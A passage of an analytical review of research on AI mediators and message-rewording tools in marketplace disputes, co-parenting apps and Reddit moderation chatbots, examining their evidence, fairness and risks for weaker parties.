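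After each message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5 mini rated from 1 to 10 whether the AI mediator should step in. If the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. Human and AI mediators had almost the same instructions. They were to let the two sides resolve the dispute themselves if possible, but could step in if someone made personal attacks or impossible demands, the talks stalled, the two sides misunderstood each other, or someone asked for help. The researchers also told the AI to act "neutral" and guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement".

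That list does not include unfair deals. The mediator might never step in if a seller politely talks a buyer out of a refund they are owed, but it probably would if the buyer swore about it. The researchers chose the cut-off because, in an earlier test on recorded disputes, it produced more interventions in disputes that ended in a walk-away. That makes sense if the aim is to rescue failing negotiations, but it does not protect someone who calmly agrees to a bad settlement.

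### What the mediator could see

Before the chat, each side divided 100 points among the issues to show how much it cared about them. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points. Hale and Gratch used the same points to measure *integrative potential*, the scope for a trade that benefits both sides:

IP = 1 − (x_buyer · x_seller) / (‖x_buyer‖ ‖x_seller‖)

Here x_buyer and x_seller are the two lists of points, and the fraction measures how similar they are. The result is 0 if both sides care about the issues in the same proportions and 1 if they care about entirely different ones. The AI buyer always put 57 points on getting a refund. The formula gives 0.08 for a seller who puts all 100 points on avoiding a refund, and more than 0.7 for a seller who cares only about removing the buyer's review, because that seller can pay the refund in exchange for the removal.

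The researchers gave each side its points for every issue it won in an agreement, or half the refund points for a partial refund. A walk-away scored zero. The joint gain was the sum of the two sides' scores.

A mediator on a real marketplace would not have these lists, so it would have to ask buyers and sellers what they wanted most, or infer it from their messages and past complaints. As Stulberg warned, they might hide their priorities, since the mediator works for a company that may value a large seller more than an occasional buyer. Hale and Gratch don't report telling sellers that the mediator could see their points.

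The lists may also have been a poor guide to what people wanted by the end of the dispute. When sellers ranked their preferences again afterward, the new rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the original ones. Some may have learned during the argument that an apology mattered more to them than they had expected, but a mediator working from the original list could keep offering them money.

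### Calmer messages, but no clear rise in settlements

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes ending in a walk-away | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | none |
| Opportunities at which the mediator suggested a trade-off | 38% | 7% | none |

The differences in walk-aways could easily be due to chance (p = .53), and the groups were too small to detect a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with the AI mediator reducing walk-aways by 25 percentage points or increasing them by 11, compared with no mediator.

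Even without a mediator, people facing the AI buyer walked away far more often than the 19% rate in disputes between humans. The AI buyer may have been more stubborn or more irritating than a person. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that the results may not apply when both disputants are human.

The clearest effect was on the sellers' language. GPT-4.1 scored each message by dividing a total of 1 among six emotions and a neutral category. For example, it gave "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD" 0.9 for anger. Hale and Gratch added the scores for anger, fear and sadness, then compared the totals for the seller's messages immediately before and after each intervention. The average fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI mediator but did not fall significantly with the human mediators.

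People often cool down after an outburst anyway, so the researchers also needed a comparison without intervention. They had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in, and found no significant fall there either. This makes it more likely that the AI's messages caused the change. Joy and compassion also rose after the AI's messages, from 0.09 to 0.14, but this change did not differ significantly between the three groups.

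The emotion scores are less reliable. The researchers asked 255 people to rate 50 of the sellers' messages and compared their ratings with the model's. The correlation was 0.58 for anger and 0.44 for compassion, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. When Hale and Gratch analysed the negative emotions separately, fear and anger showed the strongest effects (p = .07 for each). Some of the measured calming therefore comes from fear scores that barely correlated with people's ratings.

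People can also write calmer messages without feeling calmer. If a mediator asks a seller to choose between two offers, the seller's next message will probably discuss the offers and contain fewer accusations than the one before, even if the seller is still furious. This shift is useful if both sides want to settle. But Hale and Gratch report no ratings of how sellers felt or how fair they found the process, although the original KODIS questionnaire asked about fairness.

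Novices are also a weak standard of comparison. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had novices mediate 98 live disputes between people. The disputants settled 81% of the time when the novice intervened and 77% when the novice stayed silent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The novices nevertheless rated their own performance higher than the disputants did.

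Hale, Kim and colleagues also found that fewer disputes ended in a walk-away when novices stepped in at roughly the same points as GPT-4o would have. The rate was 11% in the half of disputes where the timing was most similar and 29% in the other half. The researchers take this as a sign of the model's promise. But a novice and a model would both mostly stay silent in an easy dispute, so similar timing may partly reflect how easy the dispute was.

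### A neutral mediator that proposes terms

Some of the AI mediator's messages came close to drafting the settlement. In one, it offered the parties two packages. In the first, the buyer would post a brief apology, and the seller would remove or update its review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund but pay the postage, and both would post neutral updates to their reviews. The human mediators' suggestions were much vaguer. One was that both sides "will have to make some compromises". Hale and Gratch recognise that the AI's approach is closer to evaluative mediation than to simply helping people talk.

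Either side could refuse, so the AI didn't impose a decision, but each package contained a judgment about who was at fault. If the listing did say "Kobe Bryant", the buyer has nothing to apologise for and shouldn't have to pay for the return. If it didn't, the seller may owe nothing. A compromise can look neutral only because the mediator hasn't established what the listing said.

In the experiment there was no listing to check, so compromise may have been the best anyone could do, although the AI did ask for evidence and clarification more often than the humans. A real marketplace usually has a record of the listing, and its mediator could show both people the listing as it appeared on the day of the sale before suggesting anything. That would probably upset whoever turned out to be wrong, but it would be fairer than offering a 20% credit to someone who is owed a full refund.

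The measure of joint gain doesn't include this kind of fairness. Hale and Gratch found that the AI's advantage over the human mediators grew as integrative potential rose, but the result for the two sides' combined points was only marginally significant (p = .056). The result was significant for the sellers' own gain (p = .04) but not for the AI buyer's (p = .16). Because a walk-away counted as zero, higher scores may reflect more agreements as well as better ones. The researchers also didn't compare joint gains with those in unmediated disputes, so this analysis can't show whether the AI did better than no mediator.

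Even a clear rise in joint gain could be bad for people outside the dispute. The AI buyer lost 14 points by taking down its review, while the average seller gained about 30, so removing the review added about 16 points to the total whether or not it was true. The scoring left out future customers, who might have relied on a warning about misleading listings. This is a small example of Susskind's concern about absent parties. A marketplace's mediator could avoid the problem by refusing to bargain over accurate reviews, though it would then have less to offer an angry seller.

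### What sellers knew about the AI

Sellers learned in a debriefing at the end which of the other participants were AI. Those whose buyer and mediator were both AI had first spent a random time, averaging about five minutes, in a waiting room, although no person was going to join them. The delay presumably made it seem that the system was looking for other people.

Letting people think a machine is human is easier to defend in an experiment than in a product. The university's ethics board had classed the study as minimal risk, the researchers told everyone the truth within the same session, and people might not have become angry with a buyer they knew to be a machine. None of these reasons would apply to a marketplace that let customers assume its mediator was human. Customers might take a suggestion to apologise more seriously if they thought it came from a person.

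The sellers weren't told that the mediator was an AI, so the results also may not apply to an openly labelled one. Labelling flattering advice as AI-written didn't weaken its effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but a disputant who dislikes the proposed terms might use the label as a reason to dismiss them. Hale and Gratch could have tested this by telling half the sellers that the mediator was an AI.

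### Agreement without satisfaction

A higher settlement rate would not show that people were satisfied. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) explored this in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, using AgentMediation, a system in which language models act out mediations. They used 330 real civil disputes from a Chinese court database and gave the simulated parties different ways of handling conflict. Language models also scored the results from 0 to 100.

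When every party put the other side's interests first, 97% of the mediations ended in agreement. The consensus score was 75.50, but the satisfaction score was only 53.35. When every party looked for a solution that served both sides, agreement and consensus were almost the same, at 99% and 76.25, but satisfaction was higher, at 61.10. Chen and colleagues call the first pattern "surface-level consensus", in which people agree outwardly but remain unhappy. A buyer who accepts store credit just to end an argument would be an example.

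The evidence that real people behave this way is weak. The researchers had instructed the accommodating parties to put their own interests second, so their low satisfaction is unsurprising. It was also only slightly below the 54.77 scored by parties with no assigned style. Satisfaction was the hardest outcome to judge. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the model's ratings and those of legal experts was 0.358. Agreement among the experts was no better, at 0.344.

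The simulation is still a useful warning against judging a mediator only by how many disputes end in agreement. A company that did so would see rates of 97% and 99% and conclude that the two approaches worked equally well. It would do better to ask buyers and sellers separately, perhaps a week later, whether they had wanted the deal or had just given up.

### Why the merchant seems more believable

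Some marketplaces let other users decide these disputes. *CyberJurors* (2026) describes "crowdsourced juries" on e-commerce platforms, which apply the platform's own flexible conventions instead of legal rules. A juror's vote is closer to arbitration than to mediation, but jurors, like evaluative mediators, have to judge whose account is more credible.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, studied how people judge disputes when one side is more powerful. They used 100 real disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp, where users vote on whether a customer's review or the merchant's reply is more reasonable. They treated merchants as the stronger side because merchants usually have more information, more experience with complaints and better knowledge of the rules.

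The researchers then made small changes to the disputes without altering the core facts. In one dispute, a customer complained about a new bakery's prices, its limit on how many people could enter and its rule that customers pay separately. One version added a claim that the prices broke the platform's guidelines. Another added a web address with no content behind it to the bakery's reply. Most kinds of change appeared in two versions, one altering the customer's statement and one the merchant's.

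Fifty people each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale, from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. Half judged alone, while the other half saw advice that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written this advice themselves, using the verdicts and best reasons of Dianping's voters.

The effect sizes below show how far each change moved people towards the merchant. Each is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. An effect size of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

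| Change to one side's statement | Judging alone | With advice labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a platform rule | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Links to an outside source | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.31 |
| Threatens a penalty | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mentions compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Uses technical terms | 0.24 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Adds irrelevant text | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The advice seems to have cut the effect of threats by more than half and the effect of technical terms by about half. The effects of compensation and irrelevant text barely changed. The effect of citing a rule more than doubled, and the effect of linking to a source became statistically significant. Li and colleagues conclude that AI advice reduces most biases towards the stronger party but amplifies a few.

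In several cases, the shift favoured the merchant regardless of who had made the added statement. Interviews with 15 participants suggest why. One participant regarded a customer's threat as an emotional outburst but a merchant's threat as normal or official. Participants saw a merchant's offer of compensation as sincere and a customer's request for it as opportunistic. The mediators in the carpet-cleaning case may have reacted similarly.

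Some of these reactions may be reasonable. A refund offer is some evidence that the merchant is behaving reasonably, and a relevant platform rule should affect the verdict. The empty link is a better test of bias because it provides no evidence. One participant who saw the advice trusted such links more, assuming the AI had verified them. Another thought that a rule must be reliable if the AI had cited it. Li and colleagues call this a "legitimizing" effect.

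The evidence that the advice made any bias worse is weaker than the table suggests. When Li and colleagues compared the two groups' judgments directly, they differed significantly only for threats (p = .014), where the advice helped the customer. For rules, there was no detectable difference (p = .602). Part of the rise in effect size for rules, from 0.24 to 0.52, occurs because judgments varied less among people who saw the advice, so the same average shift counts as a larger effect. Multiplying the effect sizes by the reported standard deviations gives average shifts of about 0.28 points without the advice and 0.46 with it. For links, the shifts are about 0.26 and 0.30, so the advice hardly created a new bias.

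The experiment also can't separate the effect of the AI label from that of the advice, because the comparison group had no advice. A third group could have read the same text labelled as coming from experienced users. No model wrote the advice, so the results don't show whether a model would itself favour merchants. *CyberJurors* warns that models can bring their own biases to such verdicts. Meituan, which owns Dianping, helped to fund *Power Echoes* and employs three of its authors.

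Advice that gave reasons against the other side's position moved people towards the customer (p = .008), while advice that gave reasons for one side, or a mixture, had no significant effect. Participants said that the criticisms exposed flaws they had missed. An AI mediator may therefore help a customer more by pointing out what a merchant's reply fails to address than by restating the customer's complaint sympathetically.

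The finding about rules is still worth testing with a real mediator, because a shop that answers hundreds of complaints can learn to mention "platform policy" in every reply, while a customer may complain only once a year. If the mediator repeats the phrase in its summary, readers may assume that it has checked the policy. The mediator should quote the rule and say whether it covers the purchase, or tell both sides that it couldn't find one.

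### Speaking up for the weaker side

A mediator could try to correct a power imbalance by arguing the weaker person's case itself. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two ways of doing this in simulated office discussions. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus, and the researchers gave the two sides information that led them to prefer different options.

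Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o regularly questioned the emerging consensus with its own counterarguments. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors knew that an AI was taking part but not that it might be passing on the junior's views. The researchers expected this secrecy to protect the junior.

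The private channel made juniors feel less safe disagreeing and more marginalised. On a seven-point scale, their sense that it was safe to disagree averaged 4.25 without AI, 4.08 with the counterarguments and 3.17 with the private channel. Their feeling of being marginalised averaged 3.46 without AI, 2.92 with the counterarguments and 4.42 with the private channel. They wrote more with the private channel, so a company that measured only participation might have considered it a success.

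The interviews suggest an explanation. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did the junior little harm when the AI was presenting its own argument, but when it was presenting the junior's, the junior had to watch colleagues dismiss the argument and couldn't openly defend it. Some juniors also disliked the AI's wording or the wait before it posted. One wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the group's decision.

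Only 12 juniors tried each version, and an office hierarchy differs from a dispute over a purchase. A customer has usually complained openly already, so hiding the source of an argument would achieve little. It would also be hard to reconcile with a mediator's role, since the merchant would be responding to the customer's argument while believing it was the view of a neutral third party. The private channel is suspect under the hidden-influence account of manipulation, even though it was meant to help the weaker person.

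The counterarguments are a more promising model, particularly because the researchers designed them as questions. In the jersey dispute, the mediator could ask the seller for the original listing without hiding that the buyer had already asked for it. It could ask the buyer an equally hard question, such as whether the price was realistic for a Kobe Bryant jersey. If the seller ignored the question, the mediator could ask again before proposing any terms, so that the seller didn't gain by staying silent.

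Juniors were more satisfied with the group's decision when the AI offered its own counterarguments. But across the study, the groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time. A marketplace that judged its mediator by customer satisfaction could count a similar improvement as a success even if no customer received a larger refund.

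## Apps that reword angry messages between separated parents

Separated parents may have to exchange messages about school, money and handovers for years, whereas a buyer and a seller can stop dealing with each other once their dispute is over. Co-parenting apps give parents a separate channel for these messages, usually with a shared calendar and a message record that neither parent can delete. Several now use AI to reword what the parents write.

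Human mediators also reword what people say. Stulberg's mediator, for example, turned a neighbour's demand about a stereo into a proposal. But that mediator had heard the original insult and was working with both neighbours. An app that rewords a draft helps the parent who is typing, and the other parent may never know the message was changed.

### What each parent sees

Suppose Craig drafts a message to his former wife, Hannah, about their daughter: "You're useless. Bring Ellie back late on Sunday and you'll regret it." In the American app OurFamilyWizard, a feature called ToneMeter highlights the hostile sentences in red. If Craig presses a button, Writing Assistant suggests a new version, perhaps "Please bring Ellie back by six on Sunday." OurFamilyWizard's *How do I use Writing Assistant?* explains that he can choose one of five tones (considerate, casual, neutral, direct or professional),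 edit the suggestion or keep his own words. The company stores only the message he sends and keeps no record of whether the assistant helped write it.

Hannah doesn't see the draft or the warning. According to OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter AI*, while the company was testing the tool, she would have received a general notice that Craig might be using it, but nothing telling her which messages it had changed.

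TalkingParents, a rival app, launched a similar tool in March 2026. It rates a draft as positive, neutral or negative and points out wording that may seem blaming, defensive or hostile. It can also rewrite the draft in a "grey rock" style, which is brief and unemotional, or a "yellow rock" style, which adds some politeness. Only the parent writing the message sees the rating, and the app's permanent record doesn't show that the tool was used.

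BestInterest's Message Shield rewrites hostile messages before the recipient reads them, and the sender doesn't have to agree or even use the app. If Hannah installed it, Craig could send his original draft and she might read only that he wants Ellie home by six. The app also checks the messages its user sends.

There is little evidence on how well these tools work. OurFamilyWizard says its tool helped to rewrite over 10,000 messages for 2,500 parents in a six-month beta test, and that 90% of testers found the rewrites helpful. That is about four messages per parent, and the senders judged the rewrites. The company also says messages are now less likely to trigger conflict, but gives no figure. Australian National University's *Post-Separation Parenting App Information* notes that nobody has data on whether parenting apps achieve their aims. In 2021 and 2022, before these AI tools came out,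 the university's researchers had 30 divorce mediators play hostile parents on nine apps. The mediators became less enthusiastic about the apps after trying them.

### Optional tools and court orders

OurFamilyWizard's *AI with Intention* (2025) describes the company's AI features as "100% optional", but a model court order that the company offers to judges (OurFamilyWizard, 2025) states that the parents "shall utilize" ToneMeter AI. Under the same clause, parents can apply a suggestion and edit it before sending, and they remain responsible for what they send. The Circuit Court of Jefferson County, Missouri's *Order Regarding Parent Communications* includes nearly the same wording as an optional clause. A judge there may therefore order this, but the form doesn't show how often judges do.

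The clause probably means that Craig and Hannah must have the tool check their drafts but needn't accept its rewrites. With no log of its use, a judge would probably struggle to find out whether they had obeyed. A parent afraid of losing custody might accept every suggestion anyway.

Other clauses in both orders make this more serious. The parents must send nearly all their messages through the app, and courts can admit its records as evidence, though in Missouri only if nobody objects in writing. The parents must also keep their subscriptions until their youngest child turns 18, unless a judge ends the order sooner. The Australian guide recommends that orders like this expire after a set period, so that parents aren't stuck with an app that isn't helping.

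The model order says that using the app doesn't in itself violate an existing protection order, so the company evidently expects some users to be victims of abuse. *Considerations for Judges and Supervised Visitation Providers*, a guide to technology safety, says that orders to use co-parenting apps are especially common where there has been abuse.

Some apps also penalise parents who ignore a warning. Custody X Change flags negative words in a draft, and if the parent sends them anyway, it prints them in bold in any report of the messages. This keeps the original wording, which is useful if one parent is threatening the other. But if the software also treats "you hit her" as negative, that accusation would appear in bold too, and a hurried reader might take it for hostility.

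### Before sending, on receipt or in the open

An AI mediator could intervene in Craig's message at three points, which differ in who agrees to the intervention, who knows about it and what information is lost.

| | Before sending | On receipt | In the open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ToneMeter checks Craig's draft | BestInterest filters what Hannah reads | A mediator replies in the parents' shared thread |
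| Consent | Craig decides, unless a court has ordered it. Hannah has no say. | Hannah decides. Craig has no say. | Both could agree beforehand, but a mediator could also post uninvited. |
| Disclosure | Hannah can't tell which words are Craig's. | Hannah knows about the filter. Craig may not. | Both parents see what the mediator writes. |
| Loss of information | If Craig accepts the rewrite, neither Hannah nor a judge sees the threat. | Hannah may miss the threat, but the original could still be kept. | The original stays visible. |

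Filtering messages on receipt is the easiest approach to defend on grounds of consent. Hannah has asked for the protection, so it isn't paternalistic, and Craig has no right to make her read his insults. But the filter could hide something she needs to know. If Craig's message also mentions that he was outside her flat last night, removing this to spare her distress makes her less safe. The app should notify her that it has removed a threat and let her, or somebody she trusts, read the original.

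An AI mediator that replies in the open conversation hides nothing, but by then the recipient has already read that she is useless. The main attraction of rewording messages before delivery is that it can prevent this, but the original may be lost permanently.

Even an honest sender can lose important details this way. In one example from Westermann and colleagues' GPT-4 prototype, a man writes that he told his neighbour on 3 April about a tree hanging over his lawn. In GPT-4's version, he "noticed" the tree on 3 April, and there is only a vague mention that he had addressed the issue. If the case went to court, the date he told the neighbour could matter a great deal.

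Newer models probably make fewer mistakes like this, and a careful sender would catch them, though a tired parent might not. OurFamilyWizard promises in *ToneMeter & Writing Assistant* that its assistant doesn't delete important details. But deciding which details are important means judging the dispute. For example, a sentence about last month's missed visit could be a pointless dig or the whole reason for the message.

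### An experiment with arguments about gun control

The best experimental precedent for rewording messages before they are sent comes from politics. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*) paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation to chat online. In some pairs, one person had an assistant running on GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. It intervened at the first message longer than four words and at every other turn after that, whether or not the message was rude.

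Each time, the assistant offered three alternatives. One restated the other person's point, another affirmed that their view was legitimate, and the third was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. The study had 1,574 participants. Argyle and colleagues report that the assistant suggested 2,742 rephrasings and that participants accepted 1,798 of them, about two-thirds. But they also report that rephrasings replaced only 899 messages, exactly half of 1,798. The article doesn't explain the difference, so the acceptance rate is uncertain.

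The person receiving the messages benefited most. People whose partners had been given at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected than people in unassisted chats did. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on *democratic reciprocity*, a willingness to listen to political opponents and respect their right to a view. That difference was about 6 points when the chat ran to its full length. The people using the assistant didn't rate their conversations as better, but they too became more willing to respect their opponents.

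Neither group changed its views on gun policy any more than people in the unassisted chats did. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that a model can improve a conversation without pushing people towards a position. The result does rule out one kind of manipulation. However, the partners felt better understood partly because of sentences that a model had written, and someone can send "I can see you care a lot about this" without taking in anything the other person said. The senders' own respect also increased, which suggests that the effect was at least partly sincere.

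The researchers also found no remaining benefit when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Parents who message each other every week would at least keep using the tool. But the participants were strangers chatting about guns, with no shared history, and they could leave whenever they liked. Many did, and only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the intended length. Hannah can't leave, and a sentence that makes her feel understood might lead her to agree to something she would otherwise refuse.

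Later studies have used newer models and better comparisons. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) describes work by Kambhatla and colleagues in which Americans judged comments rephrased by a model to be more receptive to opposing views than the originals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) tested suggestions from GPT-4o in group discussions. Some participants got suggestions based only on their own opinion, others got suggestions that also considered the rest of the group's opinions, and others saw only a fixed sentence advising them to acknowledge others' points and look for common ground. Argyle and colleagues had no reminder-only group like this, so they couldn't tell how much of the benefit came from the model's wording rather than from a reminder to be considerate. A co-parenting app could show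 such a reminder without changing anyone's messages.

### What a label does to an apology

If Hannah knew which of Craig's messages the software had reworded, she might read them differently. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this with 399 people and invented scenarios. In their first study, people read a message from a friend called John, who either apologised or blamed them for a neighbourhood event that had gone badly. Half the messages carried a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of them. Readers rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to communicate like that. The researchers combined the two ratings:

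Signal validity for warmth = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence of whether John is warm or cold. If readers rate an apology 8 for a warm person and 4 for a cold one, the score is 0.67. With the label, an apology was weaker evidence that John was warm, and blame was weaker evidence that he was cold. In the second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies, but not for blame or boasting.

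Hannah may be right to discount a labelled apology, since it shows less about whether Craig has changed. But a father who is truly sorry and writes badly would lose some of the credit he deserves. A general notice that he might be using AI could be worse, because it may cast doubt on the messages he wrote alone. These were imaginary friends, though, and people who have known each other for ten years have other evidence about each other.

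### When one parent is abusive

Craig might choose a version that reads, "Please have Ellie back by six on Sunday so that we can avoid any further difficulties." Hannah remembers what happened the last time there were "difficulties", so she would still see the threat, but a judge reading the record would see a father who wants his daughter home on time.

The tool could also work against Hannah when she writes. Suppose she drafts, "You're not coming to the flat. You broke the door last time and Ellie hid in the bathroom." It might suggest, "I'd prefer to meet at the library. Thank you for understanding." This would remove the facts along with the anger, as in Grillo's account of divorce mediation. The new version may well be the safer message to send that evening, but after a year of such messages, the record would show two courteous parents, and Craig's lawyer could ask why she had never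 mentioned the door.

In *How to Benefit When Your Co-Parent Uses AI to Communicate*, on the TalkingParents website, family therapist Andrews describes parents who fear that the court "won't see what I'm really dealing with". Andrews accepts that AI can make blame, pressure or coercion sound more reasonable than it is. The article is evidence that parents have this fear, but it doesn't show that a court has been misled.

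There is better evidence about harm from the apps in general. Irving (2024), in *Post-Separation Parenting Apps in the Context of Family Violence*, analysed survey answers from 33 mothers in five countries who had experienced controlling, abusive or violent behaviour through an app they were using. Nine reported only negative effects on conflict, stress, safety or the complexity of their lives. Seven of those nine said the other parent had entered false information, compared with 9 of the 24 mothers who reported only positive effects. Five described fathers using the record to make themselves look good or the mother look bad. One feared that a court would accept "whatever parenting fantasy he wants to make up" as a fair record.

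Some of the messages were polite. On Mother's Day, one woman's former partner, who she said had raped her, sent her a warm note about how good a mother she was. She believed he had sent it to upset her, and that she would look unreasonable in court if she objected. Another mother said that the father used questions about their child to try to find out where she was. A tone checker would probably pass these messages because their wording isn't hostile.

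These mothers were describing their own experiences, which were not verified, and they did not say that AI had written the messages. Their accounts are evidence that abusive parents use civil messages and false records to control people, but Irving's survey doesn't show that rewording tools make this worse. The fear that they do is reasonable, since they make civil wording easier to produce, even for a parent who couldn't manage it alone.

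In *Post-separation Parenting Apps as Tools for Control and Resistance* (2026), Irving and Boxall interviewed 18 separated mothers and again found that record-keeping was central both to the control they suffered and to their resistance. A record would be less useful for resistance if software had removed the threats from it. Judges seem to see this problem, since the Australian guide says they tend to prefer reading parents' raw communication.

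### Protection and the right to refuse

Twenty-two of the other 24 mothers said that using an app had reduced their stress, and 15 felt safer. Ten credited the apps with reducing unwanted contact, particularly offensive language. One explained that her app blocked swear words and flagged threats, so the father had become "far more careful" and she was much less anxious. Others said that the fathers behaved better because a judge or lawyer might read the messages.

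One father got around his app's language filter by sending insults as screenshots. The 24 to 9 split isn't a success rate, because Irving asked about outcomes only if a mother was still using an app, and people tend to give up on apps that don't help. The harmed mothers had been separated for longer, 6.9 years on average compared with 3, which Irving takes as a possible sign of more entrenched control. The survey covered whole apps, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from language filters and how much from the record.

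Still, a parent who dreads opening every message has a strong claim to some relief. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) proposes that AI-written replies can take over some of the emotional work of answering a harasser. App store reviewers of BestInterest, some of whom describe abuse, describe similar relief from its filter, though they aren't a random sample of users. Andrews also argues that calmer messages from the other parent can spare the recipient distress even if the sender hasn't changed.

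Evidence can be lost without AI too. A father who writes politely because he knows a judge may read his messages leaves the same clean record as one who accepts a rewrite. He could also ask his sister to tone down the draft, and nobody would expect him to disclose it. But his sister might refuse to help him polish a threat, and a tool could do the same. It could offer to remove "useless" from Craig's draft but decline to reword "you'll regret it", and tell him why. This would protect Hannah only partly, since Craig might then paste the message into an ordinary chatbot, but the co-parenting app wouldn't have helped him reword the threat.

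Private suggestions that parents can refuse respect their choices better than automatic rewriting does. This argument is stronger for a parent who chose the tool and can switch it off than for one whom a judge has ordered to use it. It also applies only to the sender. Craig's freedom to reject a suggestion gives Hannah no say over what she or the court sees.

The app could address this by keeping the original drafts, but that could hurt Hannah too. People write things in drafts that they would never send, and Craig's lawyer could demand to see hers. If she thought a judge might read them, she would have good reason not to use the tool. Keeping the originals is much easier to justify when the app rewords messages Hannah receives, because Craig has already sent them and she can decide whether to show them to anyone.

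## Chatbots sent to Reddit users whose comments were removed

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that talked privately with Reddit users after a subreddit had removed their comments. Co-parenting apps, by contrast, try to catch a hostile message before the other parent reads it. The researchers call their approach rehabilitative, as opposed to punishing people with removals and bans. It is an odd kind of mediation, because the people the comments were aimed at took no part. But it is a good test of paternalism, because none of the users had asked for help to behave better.

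### Who received an invitation

The researchers approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, and seven subreddits agreed to take part. The seven included r/aww, with 37 million members, r/tifu, r/creepyPMs and two forums about India. A user qualified if the subreddit had removed one of their comments and if Perspective, a free toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rated that comment high enough on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold was 0.7 if a human moderator had removed the comment and 0.85 if an automatic filter had.

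The bot invited 7,393 people, and 893 (12%) agreed to take part without payment. The researchers randomly assigned 553 of them to a chatbot and 340 to a control group, which the bot didn't contact again. The count of 553 conversations includes people who never answered the chatbot's opening question. Both groups had agreed to take part, so differences between people who accept such an invitation and people who ignore it don't distort the comparison.

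In the first wave, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" The default bot had instructions to help the person understand why the comment was inappropriate. A storytelling bot had instructions to do this by telling stories about the dangers of toxic comments, and a norms bot by citing the subreddit's rules or pointing out that most people never post such things.

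Many people became defensive or found these bots condescending, so the researchers changed the approach for the second wave. One new bot opened by asking what makes online conversations productive or unproductive. The other, called "not proud", asked whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of. Both had instructions to be "really casual and friendly" and not to focus on specific comments.

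| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | August to December 2023 | December 2023 to April 2024 |
| Subject of the invitation | A removed comment that the bot had flagged as toxic | How the person interacts on Reddit |
| People who accepted | 396 of 1,995 (20%) | 497 of 5,398 (9%) |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The redesign may have been less successful than it looks, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two waves. The vaguer invitation drew less than half the response, and the people most likely to argue may have ignored it. By a rough calculation, if everyone who accepted had talked to a bot, both waves would have produced two or three reflective conversations for every 100 people invited, while hostile conversations would have fallen from five or six to about one. The new approach may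 therefore have avoided a lot of hostility without getting many more people to reflect. The "not proud" question also asks for an admission, so anyone who answers it sincerely is already partway to counting as reflective.

### No measurable change in conduct

Foote and colleagues tracked participants for four weeks before and after the comment's removal. They measured how much people posted, how toxic their comments were according to Perspective, and whether a moderator removed another of their comments. In the second wave, they also recorded whether Reddit suspended the account. None of the bots produced a statistically significant change in any of these measures compared with the control group.

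In the control group, the chance of having another comment removed within the month was roughly 70% in the first wave and 58% in the second. The estimated effect of the first-wave bots was −2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −13 to +8. The second-wave estimate was close to zero, with an interval of about 8 points either way. The bots could therefore have modestly reduced or increased the chance of another removal.

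The researchers think the people who had good conversations may rarely have posted toxic comments anyway, leaving little room for improvement. People with more toxic histories did have more hostile conversations, but the statistical model behind this finding explains less than 5% of the variation in hostility. The removal figures from the first wave also count against the explanation, because people who had reflected were, if anything, more likely than others to have another comment removed. That difference could easily be due to chance, however, and some of the comments may have been removed for breaking rules unrelated to toxicity.

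### What people say to a bot and what they do

Some of the conversations were moving. One person called talking to the bot "cathartic" and promised to spread less toxicity. Another, who said they were lonely and had nobody to talk to, explained that insults from strangers set off "pent-up anger and sadness". These conversations don't show that the bots worked, because people who reflected didn't improve measurably more than people who didn't. Hostile conversations didn't predict worse behaviour either.

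Agreeing with a bot is easy, and these users also had a reason to sound sorry, because the invitation came through the moderators' message channel soon after the subreddit had removed their comment. Others may have meant what they said but found it hard to act on, since someone who is thoughtful in a calm private chat can still be vicious when a stranger calls them an idiot.

Some participants were already aware of how they behaved. One enjoyed being able to "vent out vitriol" from the safety of a keyboard. Another admitted to being a "snarky asshole" at times but thought that calling out bad behaviour justified it. Both reflected on their conduct, in a sense, without promising to change it.

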